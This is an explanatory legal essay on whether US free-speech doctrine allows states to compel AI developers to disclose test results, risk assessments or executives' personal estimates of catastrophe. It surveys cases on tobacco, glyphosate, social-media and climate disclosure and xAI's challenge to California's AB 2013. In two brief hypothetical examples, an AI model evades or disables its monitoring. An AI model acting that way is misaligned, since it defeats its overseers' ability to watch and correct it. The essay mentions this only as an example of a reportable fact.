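The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. This protection extends to companies, though courts protect them less when they are selling something. A court would probably uphold a state law requiring frontier developers to publish test results, but would probably strike down one requiring chief executives to publish a personal probability of catastrophe. It is harder to predict how a court would treat rules requiring a company to disclose its own risk assessments, and several rulings since 2018 have made such rules harder to defend.

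### The three tests

As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain, the outcome of a case can depend on which of three tests the court applies:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for a law that tells someone what to say. The government must have a compelling interest and must show that the law is narrowly tailored to it, so the law fails if something less intrusive would work. Few laws survive.
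- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The law need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

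The third test is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. His ad promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has very little constitutionally protected interest in withholding such facts from customers.

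The Court narrowed this test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Although the notice was true, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies now argue that an accurate statement about a controversial subject is itself controversial.

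The Court added that it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". That exception might cover a warning that a chatbot gives unsafe medical advice, but warnings about human extinction have no history of being considered permissible.

### Warnings that assign blame or take sides

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make listed companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to say, in a report and on their websites, that the products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the D.C. Circuit struck down the required statement in 2014 and again in 2015, after a rehearing, but left the duties to investigate and file reports in place. It held that *Zauderer* covered advertising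 and product labels, not reports like these, and that the phrase implied that companies were to blame for a war. On the same reasoning, a court could let a state require a developer to publish its test results but strike down a requirement to add that its model "has not been found safe for humanity".

Courts have disagreed about graphic warnings on cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration's first set included a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat, along with the number of a quitting hotline. The D.C. Circuit struck them down in 2012, finding that the pictures were meant to provoke emotion and that the agency had no good evidence they would reduce smoking. The agency tried again in 2020 with realistic pictures of specific diseases. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld these under *Zauderer*, reasoning that a picture can upset people and still be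 factual. (A Texas judge later postponed the rule for reasons unrelated to free speech.)

Scientists agree that cigarettes are dangerous, but they dispute the dangers of some chemicals covered by Proposition 65, California's warning law. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, which triggered a warning requirement under the law. The US Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed with the classification. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked the requirement. The state had offered wording that described both positions, but the majority thought it still conveyed the disputed message that glyphosate was dangerous. Courts have also blocked warnings about acrylamide on similar grounds.

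Experts disagree about AI catastrophe at least as much as regulators did about glyphosate. A label reading "Some experts believe this technology could cause human extinction" would be accurate, but it might still fail in court, as California's last version of the glyphosate warning did. A legislature might do better to require disclosure of a fact that both sides accept. In 2019, for example, the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allowed. People could dispute whether the radiation was harmful without disputing what the guidelines were.

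A pending case may show how judges treat warnings on software. *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, sued New York in November over a law that makes social media platforms warn users about addictive features.

### Reports in which companies must give opinions

A state can also compel speech by requiring a company to answer questions in its own words. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* describes a law that required platforms to report how their terms of service defined and handled hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ruled for X in its challenge to the law. AEI quotes the judges' objection that the law forced a platform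 "to reveal its policy opinion about contentious issues".

California argued that platforms had already written down the opinions AB 587 required them to disclose. The Ninth Circuit held that statements about a belief do not become commercial speech just because a company has recorded that belief in a policy (Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). But the judges suggested that a state could require platforms to publish their existing policies. California settled in 2025 and gave up the disputed parts of the law.

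The month before that ruling, the same court decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which concerned a California law on children's online safety. The law required businesses to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce it. The state could demand to see these assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court still applied strict scrutiny, because businesses had to "opine on" the risk.

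Sokhansanj and Arnold note that deciding which content is harmful can involve editorial judgment about other people's speech. AI regulators could distinguish the case on that basis, because counting how often a model evades its monitors involves no such judgment. Estimating how many people the model might kill is closer to what the court objected to.

### California's climate-risk law

The most important recent ruling concerns two climate laws that California passed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates of how many companies each law reaches, roughly 1,970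 for the emissions law and 2,675 for the one on financial risks.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other groups representing businesses and farmers sued to block both laws, as reported by Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel reached different conclusions about three kinds of disclosure:

| What companies must disclose | Test | Ruling |
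|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Intermediate scrutiny | Likely constitutional |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others they don't control | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's view that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". A company's own emissions are facts about its business, which it can report without accepting blame or endorsing the state's climate policy. The court also credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It had no comparable evidence for suppliers' emissions, which companies would often have to estimate from industry averages.

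SB 261 failed because it required companies to give predictions and opinions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court said this would make them answer "a speculative and contested policy question". It thought California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

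Under that last suggestion, a state might find it easier to ban a dangerous AI model than to make the developer publish how dangerous it thinks the model is, even though most developers would consider a ban the greater intrusion.

The ruling is preliminary. A district judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part on suppliers' emissions. If it can't, the whole law could be struck down. The losing side on each point generally had until about November 23 to ask for a rehearing, and the Supreme Court could also take the case.

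### Challenges to AI disclosure laws

Elon Musk's xAI has brought the leading free-speech challenge to an AI transparency law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and discriminates against its viewpoint. It also claims that the law is too vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets.

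On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. He seemed inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

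The climate ruling helps California in this appeal because what a company trains its models on, like what a factory emits, is a fact about its own operations. But xAI could still win if the judges decide that the summaries are of little use to customers, or that the state requires more disclosure than it needs.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the California law, compared the lawsuit to an existential risk because it is unlikely to succeed but would have tremendous consequences if it did. xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI Act, objecting in part to having to disclose how it reduces bias (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*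 (2026)).

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act on free-speech grounds. Perhaps the largest companies see little to gain from suing, since they were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required it. In a lawsuit, the framework requirement would be fairly safe because it mostly asks a company to describe its own procedures. The requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments would be more vulnerable after the climate ruling.

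SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk raises a different problem, because it restricts speech instead of compelling it. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a man who falsely claimed to have won a medal, the Supreme Court refused to treat every deliberate lie as unprotected. California could probably punish a developer for a false safety claim on its sales page. It would have a harder case if the example executive denied the danger in a televised debate about AI policy, where the company was not selling anything.

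### Four possible mandates for AI developers

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The table ranks four possible laws from the easiest to defend to the hardest:

| Mandate | Likely test | Likely result | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
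| Publish safety test results | *Zauderer* or intermediate | Survives | A company's own emissions |
| Report the company's risk assessment confidentially to an agency | Intermediate, perhaps strict | Probably survives | Drug-price reports in Oregon |
| Publish the company's risk assessment | Intermediate or strict | Uncertain | California's climate-risk reports |
| Publish the chief executive's personal probability of catastrophe | Strict | Fails | Platforms' opinions in *X Corp.* |

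A statement such as "The model disabled its monitoring in 40 of 200 long tasks" is a fact about the developer's own product that a bank would want to know before buying it. The developer could still object if the state made it label the model "uncontrollable". The argument for disclosure is weaker for unreleased models, because Bernal relied on a link to an "actual or potential" transaction and nobody can buy an internal model, even if it is the company's most dangerous one. For those models, the state would have to argue that investors need the results, or that the danger to the public justifies the law under a stricter test.

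Confidential reports do not require companies to tell customers anything, and regulators have long required companies to file information. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency compelled commercial speech and survived intermediate scrutiny. But confidentiality was not enough to protect the child-safety assessments in *NetChoice* or California's demand that charities privately identify their major donors. The Supreme Court struck down the donor requirement in 2021, partly because the state hardly used the information to investigate anyone. An agency regulating AI would therefore have a better case if it could show that it reads developers' reports and acts on them.

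A published risk assessment resembles the SB 261 reports because it predicts uncertain events on a contested subject. The state's best reply is that the assessment covers harm from the developer's own models, whereas SB 261 required companies to report how the climate, and other people's responses to it, might hurt them. The state's position would be stronger if the law required developers to publish assessments they had already made for their own decisions instead of answering the state's questions, since *X Corp.* did not rule out requiring companies to disclose existing policies. But a developer could then avoid disclosure by never writing an assessment.

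### Why a personal probability is the weakest case

A mandate to reveal the 15% figure would require the example executive to state a belief. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which ended mandatory flag salutes for schoolchildren, the Supreme Court held that officials may not force citizens to confess their beliefs on matters of opinion. The executive could keep this protection while running a company, because the estimate is about AI in general, including rivals' models, and doesn't describe anything the company sells.

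The mandate wouldn't dictate the executive's number, so someone who shared Yann LeCun's views could comply by answering "almost zero." That makes it less offensive than a compulsory pledge, but the platforms in *X Corp.* could also choose their own answers. An executive who has no estimate would have to invent one, so the law would compel a statement the speaker doesn't believe.

A law requiring executives to publish their numerical estimates of catastrophic risk would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored. The government could learn more from test results, incident reports and the company's own assessments, none of which require anyone to reveal a personal opinion. It would also struggle to prove that publishing the estimates makes anyone safer.

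Requiring an anonymous survey of senior staff would be somewhat easier to defend, because no named person would have to reveal a belief and the reported median would be a factual statement about the answers. But the company would still have to publish its employees' opinions on a disputed question, and *X Corp.* suggests that putting opinions into a company document doesn't make them commercial speech. The requirement would be easier to defend if the company sent the results confidentially to an agency instead.

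The executive would have much less protection as a witness. Courts and congressional committees can usually compel answers relevant to a lawsuit or investigation, including answers about what someone believed.

### The case for deferring to legislatures

Securities law, which has for decades required companies to make statements about risk, is the best evidence that such requirements are compatible with free speech. In 1978 the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the kinds of communication that government may regulate without violating the First Amendment. The Fifth Circuit went further in 2023, when it applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule requiring companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares, which is closer to stating a belief than to reporting a measurement. The court later threw out the rule for other reasons.

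These precedents are hard to reconcile with the ruling on SB 261. If a law deserves strict scrutiny because it requires companies to predict lawsuits and damage to their reputations, much of an ordinary risk factors section looks vulnerable. The emissions reporting that the court allowed applied to large companies whether or not they were raising money, as SB 261 did. This weakens one possible defense of the ruling, that a prospectus is different because it accompanies an offer of shares.

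Some scholars would give legislatures more power to require disclosure. The law professor Robert Post argued in *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015) that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because it informs the audience. Unlike a law that makes a company withhold facts, a law that makes it disclose them gives the audience more information. On this view, courts should review compelled factual disclosures leniently even when no advertisement has misled anyone.

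The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* makes a similar argument in xAI's case. It urges the Ninth Circuit to give governments substantial leeway over laws that help the public get accurate and useful information about commercial products. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), 28 scholars and civil society groups joined another brief supporting California. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the group that filed that brief, told Transformer that repeated lawsuits could leave transparency laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". Even if developers eventually lost, the public might go without information while models became more dangerous.

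These arguments are persuasive for test results and incident reports, where the public gains facts that only the company has. They are less persuasive for personal estimates of risk, which may be sincere without being accurate or useful. Courts also have a good reason not to accept public safety as sufficient justification by itself, because a government that considered extinction fears foolish could then claim the same power to make developers tell customers that AI is safe.

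### European law

European courts ask whether a restriction on speech is proportionate, rather than choosing among the three American tests. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but permits restrictions necessary for aims such as public safety and health, and judges usually give governments wide discretion over commercial matters. In 2016 the EU's highest court upheld a rule requiring warnings with pictures to cover 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. Courts would probably review the risk assessments required by the EU's AI Act in a similar way, even though those assessments involve predictions.

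A compulsory personal estimate would still be harder to justify. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld cigarette warnings in 1997 partly because the packs attributed them to European health ministers, so smokers could see that they were not the manufacturer's own opinion. An executive forced to publish a personal estimate could not attribute it to anyone else.
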